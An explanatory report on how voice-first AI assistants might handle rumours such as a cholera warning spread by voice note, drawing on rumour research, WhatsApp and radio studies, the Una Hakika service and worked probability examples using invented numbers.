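# How voice-first AI assistants should handle rumours where news travels by voice

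## Background: rumours, voice networks and voice assistants

A voice-first assistant is an AI system that people use mainly by speaking and listening, often with no screen. Companies and aid organisations offer such assistants over ordinary phone lines and in messaging apps. Some of their users belong to an oral information network, in which people get and pass on news mainly through recorded messages, radio, phone calls and conversation. One of these users will eventually ask the assistant whether an unconfirmed claim is true. The assistant has to answer aloud, usually in a few sentences, and the user may well pass the answer on.

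Suppose a neighbour plays a market trader a recording in which a woman neither of them recognises warns that cholera has contaminated the market borehole and that people should stop drawing water there. The trader, who has a basic phone with no internet, calls an assistant and asks whether the warning is true. Nobody has tested the water yet. Cholera, a bacterial disease that spreads through dirty water, can kill within hours if untreated, so people could die if the assistant wrongly denies the rumour. Wrongly confirming it could also do harm, since families may walk to a river that is dirtier than the borehole.

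### Rumours, unresolved claims and known-false claims

A rumour is a claim, true or false, that passes from person to person without confirmation. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) distinguishes rumour from news by the strength of the evidence, so a true statement is still a rumour while the evidence for it is weak. The book gives the example of Hiroshima, where people discussed several explanations of what had happened in the week after the bombing. One was that the Allies had sprayed a fine mist of petrol over the city. Another, that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles, was correct but still a rumour at the time.

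Many rumours start with "I heard that", but people pass others on as plain fact. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported killings and chaos in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, and the reports later proved unsubstantiated. A claim can therefore be a rumour even when the speaker sounds confident or is an official, and a caller who states the borehole story as fact may have heard it only as a possibility.

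An unresolved claim is one that nobody has yet confirmed or refuted, while a known-false claim is one that reliable evidence has refuted. One known-false claim, which DiFonzo and Bordia also cite, is the old playground story that a fizzy sweet will explode in the stomach if a child washes it down with soda. An assistant can correct that story, but it cannot correct the borehole story until there is evidence to refute it. Slides on the National Academies website similarly distinguish misinformation, which is false, from rumour, which may prove true, false "or somewhere in between". The borehole story might well prove partly true, if the water turned out to be dirty but free of cholera.

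A claim's status can change with time. A rumour that the water is contaminated may be unresolved on Wednesday and known to be false on Thursday, if the district health office tests the water that day and finds it clean. A claim can also be settled without the assistant having any record of it. If a health officer confirmed it on local radio and nobody wrote that down, a search will find nothing. The assistant can then accurately say that it found no confirmation, but not that nobody has confirmed the claim.

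Definitions of rumour also differ somewhat on who can confirm a report. Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, written in the 1960s, defines rumours as reports that authoritative sources have not confirmed. DiFonzo and Bordia refer instead to how secure the evidence is. The two definitions give the same result where people trust the authorities and the authorities deserve that trust. Elsewhere they give different results, and the evidence-based definition seems safer for an assistant, which would otherwise have to treat any official statement as conclusive.

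### What people use rumours for

Early experimenters treated a rumour as a damaged message. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to another, who repeated the description to the next, and so on down a line. The accounts became shorter, kept only a few details and bent towards what the tellers already believed. Allport and Postman also proposed a formula:

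R ∼ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the formula multiplies i and a, a subject that nobody cares about, or one on which the facts are clear, should produce no rumour. Shibutani notes that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship, though he thinks the variables are the right ones. An assistant might reduce the ambiguity of the evidence about cholera, though it can't change how important the subject is to people.

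The sociologist Shibutani saw rumour as a form of group problem solving, and thought that treating it as a damaged message left out most of the process. When people want more news than official channels supply, they pool what they know, argue over it and settle on the version that seems most plausible. He cites a 1947 study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, in which many reports became more accurate as they spread because men in danger checked what they heard and stopped relying on comrades who had been wrong before. But he adds that when excitement runs high, people relax these checks and act on reports they would normally question. A cholera warning could therefore become more or less accurate as it spreads. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* applies the same general idea to the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic.

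DiFonzo and Bordia agree that rumours help people make sense of events, and add that they help people manage threats. Someone who hears that a dam is about to burst has reason to leave town before anyone verifies the report. Other rumours protect a group's standing, usually by blaming another group. The borehole story would become such a rumour if people began to say that the next village had poisoned the water. An assistant that treated it purely as a question about water quality would then miss the accusation, which is the more dangerous part.

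On this view, the caller wants to know what to make of the warning and where to get water tonight, as well as whether the warning is true. Shibutani also judged that denials usually fail, reasoning that a rumour develops only if people find it plausible. He had politics and wartime propaganda in mind and gave no measurements, so his remark is better read as a hypothesis about spoken corrections than as a finding.

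### The channels and the people who depend on them

A voice note is a short recorded message that people send and forward in a messaging app. Meta's *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp* (2022) reported 7 billion voice messages a day on the app. That figure is global and more than four years old, so it shows only that the format is common. According to Meta's developer guide *Audio messages*, voice notes on WhatsApp download automatically and have an optional text transcript, which does not help people who cannot read. Listeners often receive a forwarded note from a friend or relative, even when the speaker is a stranger. Researchers have paid the format little attention, though *Audio misinformation on WhatsApp* examines 35 misleading notes from Lebanon.

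Radio is older and still has a larger audience in Africa. Afrobarometer, a pan-African survey network, interviewed 50,961 people face to face in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025 and asked how often they got news from each of five media. *La manière dont les Africains s'informent évolue* (Conroy-Krutz, Amewunou and Amakoh, 2026, in French) reports the results. The table gives the share of each group that gets news from a medium at least a few times a week.

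| Group | Radio | Television | Social media | Other internet | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 59% | 53% | 50% | 38% | 13% |
| No formal schooling | 53% | 29% | 22% | 13% | 4% |
| Rural | 60% | 35% | 34% | 24% | 8% |
| Poorest group | 55% | 39% | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| Post-secondary education | 61% | 76% | 84% | 71% | 25% |

Radio is the only medium that reaches most people without schooling, most rural people or most of the poorest. But in the 28 countries that Afrobarometer has surveyed throughout the past decade, regular radio news listening fell from 71% to 61%. Radio also reaches fewer women (53%) than men (65%), a wider gap than for any other medium in the survey. The "social media" column includes WhatsApp, so it combines voice notes with text and video.

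The survey did not cover news heard in conversation. About 16% of respondents get regular news from none of the five media, and presumably many of them hear it from other people, but these numbers don't measure the size of that channel. News also passes between channels. When a listener phones a call-in show, a story from one street can reach a whole district in a minute, checked only if the presenter challenges it. Listeners then talk about it, and some record voice notes.

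Interactive voice response (IVR) is an automated phone service that plays recordings or answers to callers. On an older line, the caller presses one key for health, another for cholera, and hears advice recorded months ago. Newer lines put an AI model behind the same kind of phone number, so callers still need no smartphone or data. GSMA's *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (2025) describes one such line, which the company Viamo piloted in Zambia.

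The newest worldwide figures on phone ownership and internet use come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. In low-income countries only 57% do, and 32% of the population uses the internet. The difference of 25 points gives a rough idea of how many people there have a phone but do not use the internet. It is rough because the two percentages have different bases and some people go online with a borrowed phone. Worldwide, 2 billion people remain offline.

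Most people in Africa who do not use mobile internet live within range of it. According to *The Mobile Economy Africa* (2026), from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, 28% of people in Africa used mobile internet in 2024, 63% had a signal but did not use it, and 9% lived out of range. Price is one plausible reason. ITU puts the median cost of a basic mobile data package in the least developed countries at 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the affordability target of 2%.

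Reading is another barrier. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 69% of adults could read and write, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total*. That series counts people as literate if they can read and write a short, simple statement about everyday life, but someone who can do that may still struggle with a page of advice on treating water.

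These figures give the number of people for whom a spoken answer might be the only usable one, which is much larger than the number who ask an assistant about a rumour.

### How a voice assistant produces an answer

A common design for a voice assistant is a chain of separate programs. When the caller asks about the borehole, a speech recognition program first turns the sound into text. This is harder over a traditional phone line, which cuts off the high frequencies that help to distinguish some consonants. Market noise and a shortage of training recordings in the caller's language make it harder still. If the program transcribes "cholera" or the name of the market incorrectly, the later programs work on the wrong question. The transcript also omits the caller's tone, so a frightened question and an idle one may look identical.

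The transcript, the operator's standing instructions and any earlier turns of the call then go to a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to produce fitting text. Its training data ends at some date. The model can explain how cholera spreads and how to make water safer, but its training alone gives it no information about this borehole this morning.

Some assistants therefore add a search. The model writes a query, a search engine or the operator's own document store returns passages, and the model drafts its answer from them. This helps only if someone has recorded the relevant information where the search can find it. For the borehole, the search will probably return nothing or something similar enough to mislead, such as a two-year-old report of cholera at a different market. If the model treats that report as confirmation, it will give a wrong answer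 based on a real source.

Finally, a speech synthesis program reads the draft aloud and supplies the prosody, which is the pitch, speed, loudness and pauses of speech. In a simple chain, this program receives only the words, with no information about how well founded they are, so "the health office has confirmed this" and "nobody has confirmed this" may come out in the same assured voice. The caller can therefore get a wrong idea of how sure to be even when the draft is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often such statements are true. For example, of a hundred claims that a well-calibrated assistant calls 90% likely, about ninety are true.

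Other assistants use a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. It can pick up alarm or hesitation in the caller's voice, and it can usually reply faster and handle interruptions better. It can still run a search and speak from the results. Because the same model chooses the words and how they are spoken, it could in principle sound unsure when the evidence is thin, but it could also sound confident, and a transcript would not show this.

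The chain produces a written draft before any sound goes out, so an operator can log it, block it or check it against a list of official notices. Many direct models also produce text alongside the audio, but the operator then has to make sure that the text and the speech agree. An evaluator can test each link of the chain separately, but has to listen to the output of a direct model.

### What a caller loses without a screen

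On a screen, an answer about the borehole might link to a health office notice. The reader could open it, see that it was dated yesterday and judge whether it concerned the right market. A caller has only the assistant's spoken description of the notice, if the assistant gives one. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) similarly argues that false claims in podcasts, radio and voice notes spread without the hyperlinks, citations and overlays that can anchor a written claim. This position paper covers broadcast and shared audio and does not test assistants, but a phone call lacks the same aids.

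A caller also can't reread, so someone who misses the word "not" has to ask again, perhaps while paying by the minute. A caller in a hurry can't skip to the advice about boiling water. They hear the sentences in the order and at the speed that the assistant delivers them, and may hang up before the important one. Comparing notices is harder too, especially when they conflict, because a listener has to remember the first while hearing the second and can't put them side by side to check which is newer.

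These losses are smaller in a messaging app. If the assistant replies with a voice note, the user can replay it and forward it with the wording intact, though finding one phrase means listening through the rest. The caller on the basic phone has no recording, so when the neighbour asks about the borehole, the caller can only retell in their own words an answer they heard once.

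## Field studies of rumours in voice notes and on radio

### What misleading voice notes sound like

The borehole warning, spoken by a stranger on a forwarded recording, resembles the voice notes that El-Masri, Riedl and Woolley describe in *Audio misinformation on WhatsApp*. El-Masri, a Lebanese journalist and researcher, followed 16 WhatsApp groups between October 2019 and October 2020, when Lebanon went through mass protests, a currency collapse, the first months of Covid-19 and the Beirut explosion. Fourteen were public news groups, and the other two were private, one for journalists in Beirut and one for an extended family. El-Masri kept 66 notes that had appeared in both public and private groups, and checked them against news reports and investigations. Thirty-one were accurate and 35 were misleading.

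The analysis covered only the 35 misleading notes. All of them began with a greeting that implied closeness, such as "Guys, I hope you're well" or a question to a named person about the family. After several forwards, listeners therefore hear a stranger talking like a friend. Every speaker then gave a reason to trust them. About half claimed inside knowledge, usually through a relative or acquaintance at a respected institution. One said her husband had the news from his brother and sister at the United Nations. Somewhat fewer presented themselves as experts. The rest said they had seen the event themselves, mostly when violence had just happened or seemed about to.

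Speakers sounded afraid in slightly over half of the notes, panicked in about a third and angry in a fifth. Panicked speakers talked faster and louder, while frightened ones lowered their voices but still sounded urgent. Angry speakers swore, grew louder as they went on and tended to push conspiracy theories. Speakers asked listeners to forward the note in only a third of cases, but all 35 notes had circulated widely, so people evidently forward such notes without being asked.

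The study does not support programming an assistant to treat these features as signs of falsehood, because it did not compare the misleading notes with the 31 accurate ones. A nurse who had just admitted three cholera patients would probably also greet her friends, explain how she knew and sound frightened. The sample does show that a widely forwarded note can be accurate, but the figure of 31 out of 66 cannot be used to estimate how often voice notes are true in general, because El-Masri chose notes that had already spread widely, in groups that a Beirut journalist could join.

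### How far recordings spread

*Analyzing the Use of Audio Messages in WhatsApp Groups* (Maros, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) measured the spread of audio in public political groups in Brazil. During the 2018 election campaign, 6,002 people posted 28,593 audio messages in 330 groups. The researchers used software that compares sound to group copies of the same recording, which left 8,505 distinct recordings. The average recording lasted about two minutes.

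Half of the recordings were last shared within two days of first appearing, though about a fifth were still being shared after ten days. Sharing was also very uneven. A tenth of the recordings were shared more than ten times, and one was shared 270 times. If warnings about water spread in the same way, a health office that takes three days to test a borehole will often publish its result after people have stopped sharing the recording. They may still be retelling the story by then, which this method could not detect.

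Maros and colleagues looked for misinformation by transcribing the recordings automatically and comparing the transcripts with published fact-checks. They examined the 300 closest matches by hand and found misinformation in 100. The table compares the average spread of those 100 recordings with that of recordings they had not checked.

| Average per recording | Contained misinformation | Unchecked | Ratio |
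|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reached | 9.46 | 2.51 | 3.8 |
| People who shared it | 13.51 | 2.95 | 4.6 |

(The percentages printed in the paper are higher than these averages imply.) The gap is large, but part of it probably comes from how the researchers found the false recordings. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already popular, so a recording that matches a fact-check is likely to have spread widely whether or not being false helped it spread. Some of the unchecked recordings were presumably false as well. A fair test would take a random sample of recordings and check every one. Until someone does that, the result is good evidence that false audio can travel far, but only weak evidence that it travels further because it is false.

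The same team compared the words in recordings shared more than 20 times with those in recordings shared only once. The widely shared recordings contained more negations and more words about sadness, anxiety, family, work and money, while those shared once contained more anger and swearing. This fits the Lebanese notes, in which fear was much more common than anger, although the software in the Brazilian study counted words in transcripts and ignored tone.

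A few people can account for much of the misinformation. Nobre, Ferreira and Almeida (2021), in *A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp*, followed 155 of these public groups over six weeks around the election. In any one week, the ten people who shared the most misinformation were responsible for between 8% and 26% of it, counting text, images and audio together. They were rarely the same ten for long, so a list of them would soon go out of date. An assistant should not count ten callers who mention the borehole as ten independent reports, because they may all have heard about it from one person who forwards a lot of messages.

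All the Brazilian groups were political, and their administrators had posted the invitation links publicly. A warning about a local borehole is more likely to pass between relatives and neighbours in private chats, which are encrypted and which researchers can't enter without an invitation. El-Masri was able to observe two private groups only because she already belonged to them.

Audio made up a small share of messages in two counts. Javed, Shuja and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan*, collected 60,202 messages from 227 public political groups, and 4.5% were audio. They analysed only the text and images. First Draft's *An introduction to live audio social media and misinformation* reports that audio made up about 6% of the 78,462 messages a Brazilian tip line received over 12 weeks in 2018. The share may well be higher among people who can't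 read, but neither count gives a separate figure for them.

### How listeners judge a voice message

Hartwig, Sandler and Reuter (2024), in *Navigating misinformation in voice messages*, asked 15 people to think aloud after hearing four voice messages. Two were real messages from Telegram, and a researcher had recorded the other two, based on false or misleading claims in a tweet and a video. All 15 participants relied at least partly on what they already knew or on gut feeling. Two listened for swearing or other negative expressions, and some took phrases such as "I think" as a sign of opinion. Only one mentioned tone of voice.

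Most participants correctly judged the two messages that were plainly false. Many were unsure about the other two, which mixed true and false statements. That is roughly what one would expect of people who rely on prior knowledge, and it suggests that the market trader may struggle to judge a rumour about this week's water, which the trader has no prior knowledge of.

For each message, the researchers also asked participants to rate how useful each feature on a list would be for judging credibility, from 1 to 4. Words associated with conspiracy theories scored 3.8 and a suspicious-looking sender profile 3.7. A claim to expertise scored 3.1 and a call to action 3.0, while speaking speed scored 2.2 and loudness 1.9. The clues rated most useful were mostly in the words or on the screen. Several participants pointed to the emojis in one sender's name, which a person listening to a neighbour's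 phone would not see.

The study can't establish that tone has little influence on belief, because people can report only the reasons they are aware of, and a frightened voice may affect them without their noticing. The sample was also small, mostly native German speakers who took part by video call and could read the list of features. Participants often could not remember after a single hearing whether a message had contained a given feature, and this finding may carry over better to phone users. One participant remarked on "how quickly you can forget what you have just listened to". A caller who heard the borehole recording once may be unable to tell an assistant whether the woman said she had seen sick people or had only heard of them.

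### Radio, shops and churches

Claims that start online also reach people who never go online. *Misinformation and Digital Inequalities* (Gondwe, Madrid-Morales and colleagues, 2025) draws on 24 focus groups held with 182 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe in late 2019 and early 2020. The researchers ran separate groups in each country for urban and rural people, and for people under and over 50. The moderators showed everyone two false social media posts, one about plastic rice from China and one linking mobile phones to brain cancer.

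Many participants recognised the posts. Most had seen them online, but a rural Ghanaian over 50 had heard the story on the radio. Others without social media accounts said they picked up online claims in church or while shopping. Gondwe and colleagues call this everyday public talk "pavement media". A caller may therefore repeat a claim without knowing that it began as a doctored picture. If an assistant asked for the original source, the caller could usually name only the person who mentioned it, such as a shopkeeper.

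Participants also described how stories grow. A rural Nigerian said that if one person reports some killings in the town of Jalingo, the next may say that the whole town is on fire. A rural Zambian recalled a rumour that mosquito nets made men impotent, and said that people stopped using the nets and several died of malaria. Nobody verified those deaths for the study, but the account illustrates how a health rumour can harm people by turning them away from something that protects them.

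Radio stations sometimes introduce errors. One Zambian participant complained that a local station had called a woman a witch after someone found her naked early one morning. The participant knew the woman and knew she had a mental illness. Here the neighbours were better informed than the broadcaster, so an assistant that always preferred radio reports to local talk would have made the error worse.

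Several of the most careful listeners were older and rural, although younger and urban participants often described older rural people as gullible, and some older people agreed. One Zimbabwean compared newspapers with opposing political loyalties and thought a story was probably true if they all carried it. A Ghanaian resented journalists who rush out a report and correct it later. Such people often lacked a cheap way to check what they heard. Villagers in Zimbabwe said that they could afford WhatsApp, which was sometimes free, but not the data for Google or a fact-checking site.

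These are people's own recollections, and the researchers recruited participants partly through acquaintances and village leaders. They warn that they may have missed people who are entirely offline. They also call radio's part in spreading misinformation "an understudied, yet critical, area of inquiry". *WhatsApp Audios and the Remediation of Radio* (2020), a related paper in *Radio Journal*, argues from 220 Brazilian groups that voice messages borrow from the language of radio, but that is a point about style. The radio research covered here has no equivalent of the Brazilian audio count, such as a sample of call-in shows that records how often callers repeat rumours and how often presenters challenge them. The evidence on radio is much thinner than the evidence on voice notes, even though more Africans get their news from radio.

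### From report to answer in the Tana Delta

For more than a decade, aid and peacebuilding organisations have run services in which people check rumours and respond to them. One of the best documented is Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?", which the Sentinel Project started in Kenya's Tana Delta in October 2013. In the preceding year or so, massacres between the Orma and Pokomo communities there had killed about 170 people. Rumours had helped create the fear behind the massacres. The German broadcaster DW described a rumour that a Pokomo had posed as a health worker and injected Orma children with poison. A Sentinel Project worker doubted that it was true but thought that what mattered was whether people believed it.

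Boyd, Green and colleagues (2015), in *Una Hakika*, explain how the service worked and give a made-up example of a rumour passing through it. Three villages, A, B and C, lie close together, and people in A hear that someone has attacked B.

1. A resident of village A reports the rumour by free text message or phone call, or tells a trained volunteer. Staff enter it in a database with its location and topic. If a second person reports the same story, they record a further "sighting" of that rumour, which shows how widely it has spread. The staff tell the person who reported it when to expect an answer.
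2. The staff rank the rumour by criteria such as its relevance to actual or impending violence, so a reported attack goes near the top. They then ask people who are in a position to know: the police, organisations that work near village B, volunteers and other subscribers. They use several sources where they can, since any one of them may be biased. The Communication Initiative adds religious leaders and the news media to the list.
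3. The staff send the result to subscribers in village A, normally by the channel that the report came through. If the rumour is especially inflammatory, they may ask elders or religious leaders to help. They send nothing to village C, where people may not have heard the story, because some of them might notice only the part of the message that repeats it.

An assistant that answers each caller privately follows the last rule automatically, at least until the caller tells someone else. Irungu's BBC video, *The Kenyan 'rumour app' that reduces tensions amongst communities*, describes people in the area checking rumours through an app and a community radio station. A radio correction about village B would also reach village C, so radio can't follow the rule. Retelling weakens the rule whatever the channel. By the project's own figures, the average subscriber passed its updates on to 30 people.

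The staff, unlike a language model with a search tool, could find out things that nobody had yet written down. That work amounted to 369 investigations in 24 months, about one every two days, for a service that had 1,591 direct subscribers by the end. An automated assistant could take far more calls but could not send someone to village B, though it could pass the question to people who can.

How much good the service did is less clear. In April 2015 the team surveyed 968 subscribers by text message. About 28% replied, and they gave the service an average of 8.5 out of 10 for helping to prevent the spread of rumours, though people who liked it were probably more likely to answer. The lowest score, 7.4, was for the neutrality of the service and its staff, which is worrying in a place where each side suspects the other. The team also surveyed 12 villages near the beginning and end of the project.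 In the first survey, women were 16.6% more likely than men to say they knew nothing about current events, and by the second the gap had fallen to 5.4%. Boyd and colleagues caution against attributing such changes to the service. Some respondents had volunteered at village meetings, and the area was becoming calmer anyway.

The model has since spread to the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan, where the Sentinel Project set out to enrol 5,000 new subscribers and reached more than 27,000 between 2020 and 2022, according to the Humanitarian Grand Challenge (2025). That shows demand for such a service, but not that its answers were accurate or changed what people did.

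### Listening for more than the claim

Internews, a nonprofit that supports local news and information, developed its own method for handling rumours in Liberia during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. *Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context* (Fluck, 2019) lists four parts: recording which rumours are circulating, checking them, sharing accurate responses, and telling aid organisations what people are saying. The last part goes beyond fact-checking. If many people say a clinic is turning patients away, the clinic may need to change its opening hours as well as deny the rumour.

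Fieldworkers write down what people say in their own language, including questions ("is it true that…?"), complaints and general remarks, and pick out the rumours afterwards. This suits a voice assistant, whose callers will often ask a question when they mean to report something. Fluck's general description of rumour is less suitable because she assumes that a rumour contains some misinformation. She adds that rumours often contain a grain of truth, but an assistant built on her description would still start by treating the cholera warning as likely to be wrong.

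### When the rumour is true or the danger is real

Una Hakika's staff sometimes confirmed a rumour and then had to decide how to say so without provoking revenge. Boyd and colleagues write that news of a fight between a few individuals commonly grew, as it travelled to distant villages, into news of a battle between communities with several dead. Answering only "true" or "false" would mislead people, because there had been a fight but not a battle. The staff instead reported what had happened and how small it was, sometimes with advice on calming things down.

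They might also briefly delay an inflammatory answer to let tempers cool and consult local leaders. This may be sensible for news of a fight that is over, but it would be dangerous in the borehole case, because people would keep drinking the water during the delay.

Even a batch of mostly false rumours can point to a real threat. Boyd and colleagues found that the number of reports to Una Hakika tended to follow real incidents, even when most of the stories were false. Reports about al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group based in Somalia, peaked in July 2014, after it had attacked a police station in the area and killed many people in neighbouring Lamu county. Reports about a separatist movement peaked later that year, after an attack on a barracks near Mombasa. Since both peaks came after the attacks, they don't show that rumours could have given advance warning.

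Health agencies hope community feedback will help them detect outbreaks earlier. UK-PHRST (2024), a British team that helps other countries respond to outbreaks, notes that responders collect this feedback partly to trace disease that may be spreading undetected. Several calls about sickness near one market would be a reason to test the borehole, even if no caller was right about the cause.

A warning can also do harm when there is no danger. Fluck recounts how, in August 2005, a rumour of a bomb caused a stampede among pilgrims on a bridge in Baghdad, in which close to a thousand people died. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, a story that a tiger had escaped from the zoo made people want to shelter in houses that the earthquake had damaged, much as a false warning about the borehole might send families to a dirtier river.

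## What a good reply to an unverified claim has to do

The market trader who calls about the borehole asks only whether the warning is true, but probably also wants to know whether to drink the water tonight and whether to warn the neighbours. Even if the warning is probably false, it may be best for the trader to boil the water anyway, and to pass on the advice about boiling to the neighbours without repeating the story about cholera. An assistant that addresses only whether the warning is true could answer correctly and still leave the trader to make a bad decision.

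Probability and decision theory help explain why the answers differ. The calculations below use invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones for any such borehole.

### How much a voice note should change a listener's mind

Suppose that before anyone hears a rumour, the chance that cholera has contaminated this borehole is 5%. This is the prior, and a health officer might base it on the share of boreholes in the district that had cholera in similar seasons. Suppose a voice note like this one is twice as likely to circulate if the borehole is contaminated as if it is clean. That ratio, 2, is the strength of the evidence. If it were 1, the note would be equally likely either way, and hearing it would give the trader no reason to change the 5% estimate.

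Bayes' rule combines the two figures, most simply in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. One note doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is a chance of 2 in 21, or about 9.5%, so the claim is still probably false.

If the trader hears five notes from people who each recorded what they had seen themselves, the odds double five times, to 32 to 19, but if all five are copies of one recording, the odds double only once.

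| What the trader has heard | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No rumour | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One note | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Five copies of one note | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Two independent notes and three copies | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Five independent notes | 32 to 19 | 63% |

A trader who mistook five copies of one report for five witnesses would overestimate the probability more than sixfold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes the agreement of several speakers, who are presumed independent, from one speaker's word. Where news travels by voice, speakers are often not independent, and it is hard to check whether they are. People may recognise a recording they have heard before, but five neighbours who retell it in their own words sound like five sources.

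A copy can add some evidence, as when a neighbour who lives beside the borehole forwards the note only after seeing sick people there. The figures of 9.5% and 63% are therefore best read as the two ends of a range. To place a case in that range, an assistant would do better to ask whether the person who told the caller had seen anything than how many people had mentioned it.

An assistant can also create new copies of a rumour. If ten callers have heard the same voice note and the assistant tells the eleventh that many people are reporting cholera, that caller may tell others that the phone line has reports of it too. An operator can tell the health office how many people have called about the rumour, but shouldn't offer that number to callers as confirmation.

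A search that finds nothing is also evidence, though often weak. Suppose the health office would have published a notice by now in three out of ten real cases. An empty search then multiplies the odds by 0.7, because seven in ten real cases would have no notice yet, and this lowers the probability from 9.5% to about 7%. If the office would have published in nine out of ten, the same empty search would lower it to about 1%. Philosophers say a person has good "coverage" of a subject if they would probably have heard about an event had it happened. Coverage of a village borehole is likely to be poor, so "I found no reports of cholera there" will sound more reassuring than it should.

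### When to act on a claim that is probably false

Suppose boiling the water costs a family 1 unit in fuel and time, while drinking contaminated water would cost them 50. If p is the probability of contamination and boiling removes the danger, boiling saves 50 × p on average. It is worth doing when

50 × p > 1, that is, when p > 2%.

If there is a 9.5% chance that the water carries cholera, boiling it saves the family about 4.8 units on average and uses 1. They should boil it even though it is probably free of cholera.

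The prior of 5% was already above the 2% threshold, so on these numbers the family should have been boiling the water before anyone recorded a warning. Whether the trader heard one note, five copies or five witnesses makes no difference to this decision. It would matter if the family had no fuel and had to walk two hours to the nearest safe tap. That might be 20 times as much trouble as boiling, which would raise the threshold to 40%. Five independent notes would then justify the walk, but five copies would not.

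The assistant therefore needs to know only which side of the threshold the probability lies on, which is usually obvious for cheap precautions. It can be harder to tell whether a precaution is cheap, because that depends on the household. If fuel is so expensive for a poor household that boiling costs 5, the threshold rises to 10%, and the probability given a single note falls just below it. Advice that assumes everyone can boil water would be wrong for that household, so the assistant should have an alternative ready, such as chlorine tablets if a local shop or clinic has them.

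Precautions also need an end date, since the family will keep paying for fuel until somebody tells them to stop. About nine in ten warnings like this one would turn out to be false, so callers who heard "there is cholera in the borehole" would learn to ignore the line. If they heard "nobody knows yet, so boil the water until the test result is out" instead, they would have been told nothing untrue, even if the test found no cholera.

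### Accusations need a higher threshold

Now suppose people begin to say that a particular man from the next village poisoned the borehole. Let H be the harm if people act on the accusation and it is false, and B the benefit if they act and it is true. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, that is, when p > H / (H + B).

The same formula applies to boiling water. Boiling it after a false warning does 1 unit of harm (H), and boiling it after a true one brings a net benefit (B) of 49, which is the 50 units of harm prevented minus the 1 from boiling. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. For an accusation, H is large and B is small. A crowd that attacks an innocent man does enormous harm, while attacking a guilty one achieves little that testing the water and guarding the borehole would not. If H is 95 and B is 5, the threshold is 95%.

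The accusation is also much less likely to be true than the warning. For it to be true, the water must be contaminated, somebody must have contaminated it deliberately, and this man must be the one who did it. Even if five witnesses had raised the chance of contamination to 63%, and one contamination in a hundred were deliberate, the chance of deliberate poisoning by anyone would be about 0.6%.

The formula counts only consequences. The accused man is entitled to a hearing however strong the evidence looks, so a crowd may not punish him even once it is 96% sure he is guilty. The calculation does show that callers should look for actions that do little harm if the accusation is false. Villagers can guard the borehole at night or ask for a test, which would protect them from any poisoner without hurting an innocent man. Giving the man's name to the police is less safe, because they may arrest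 him before they investigate.

The same reasoning applies to passing a rumour on. If the trader tells twenty neighbours to boil their water until someone has tested it, the burden and the benefit both grow twentyfold, so the threshold stays at 2%. Telling them that the borehole has cholera is different, because the statement is probably false and may send some of them to the dirtier river. Telling them who did it is an accusation, so the high threshold for accusations applies. A good reply should therefore include a sentence that is safe to repeat, especially as hearing a rumour again may strengthen belief in it. Trials of corrections address whether it does.

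### Do rumours deserve belief?

The calculation depended on a guess that a voice note is twice as likely to circulate if its claim is true. Someone who thinks rumours are worthless would put that ratio at 1, and someone who trusts them would put it much higher. Several philosophers think rumours deserve a better reputation. Coady (2006), in *Rumour Has It*, finds the usual arguments against believing rumours and passing them on "extremely weak", and concludes that rumours are an irreplaceable source of knowledge. He bases this partly on a comparison with other ways of getting information, which is relevant to the trader because the alternative to the voice note tonight is no information.

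*Have You Heard?* (Dentith, 2013) defends rumours by distinguishing rumouring from rumour-mongering. Rumouring is the ordinary passing on of a rumour, which Dentith considers generally reliable, and rumour-mongering is passing one on maliciously. The distinction is of limited help to callers, who seldom know the motives of whoever started the story. A frightened person can also sincerely spread an error.

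One can accept much of this defence and still doubt the cholera story. If such a note were ten times as likely to circulate when true as when false, the probability would rise from 5% to only about 34%. Even a good source is often wrong about things that rarely happen. But the defence does count against an assistant that dismisses a caller because "it's only a rumour".

Evidence from African cities supports both sides. *Tuning In to Pavement Radio* (Ellis, 1989) describes what French speakers call *radio trottoir*, the unofficial discussion of current affairs in markets, bars and taxi parks. In December 1984, a riot in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, reportedly killed more than 50 people. Thousands of residents saw the killings and people talked about them for weeks, but the government media never mentioned them and a Catholic newspaper reported them only belatedly. An assistant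 that searched only government media would have found no report of the riot.

According to Ellis, listeners also judge a rumour by who is telling it. They give more credit to government drivers, servants and hairdressers, who overhear the powerful, and to market sellers and long-distance lorry drivers, who meet many people. Others may therefore believe and repeat a market trader's version of the borehole story.

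Yet a very different rumour had spread in the same city in late 1981. People said that someone had found castrated corpses and that North Korean aid workers, who were generally unpopular, had taken the genitals for rituals. Stories of foreigners who steal human organs were already old in Madagascar. As early as 1824, British missionaries reported that people feared them as kidnappers, a fear the missionaries attributed to the slave trade. Ellis argues that such rumours deserve study because they express how people see foreigners. That may well be right, but studying the rumour would not have protected an aid worker from a crowd that believed it.

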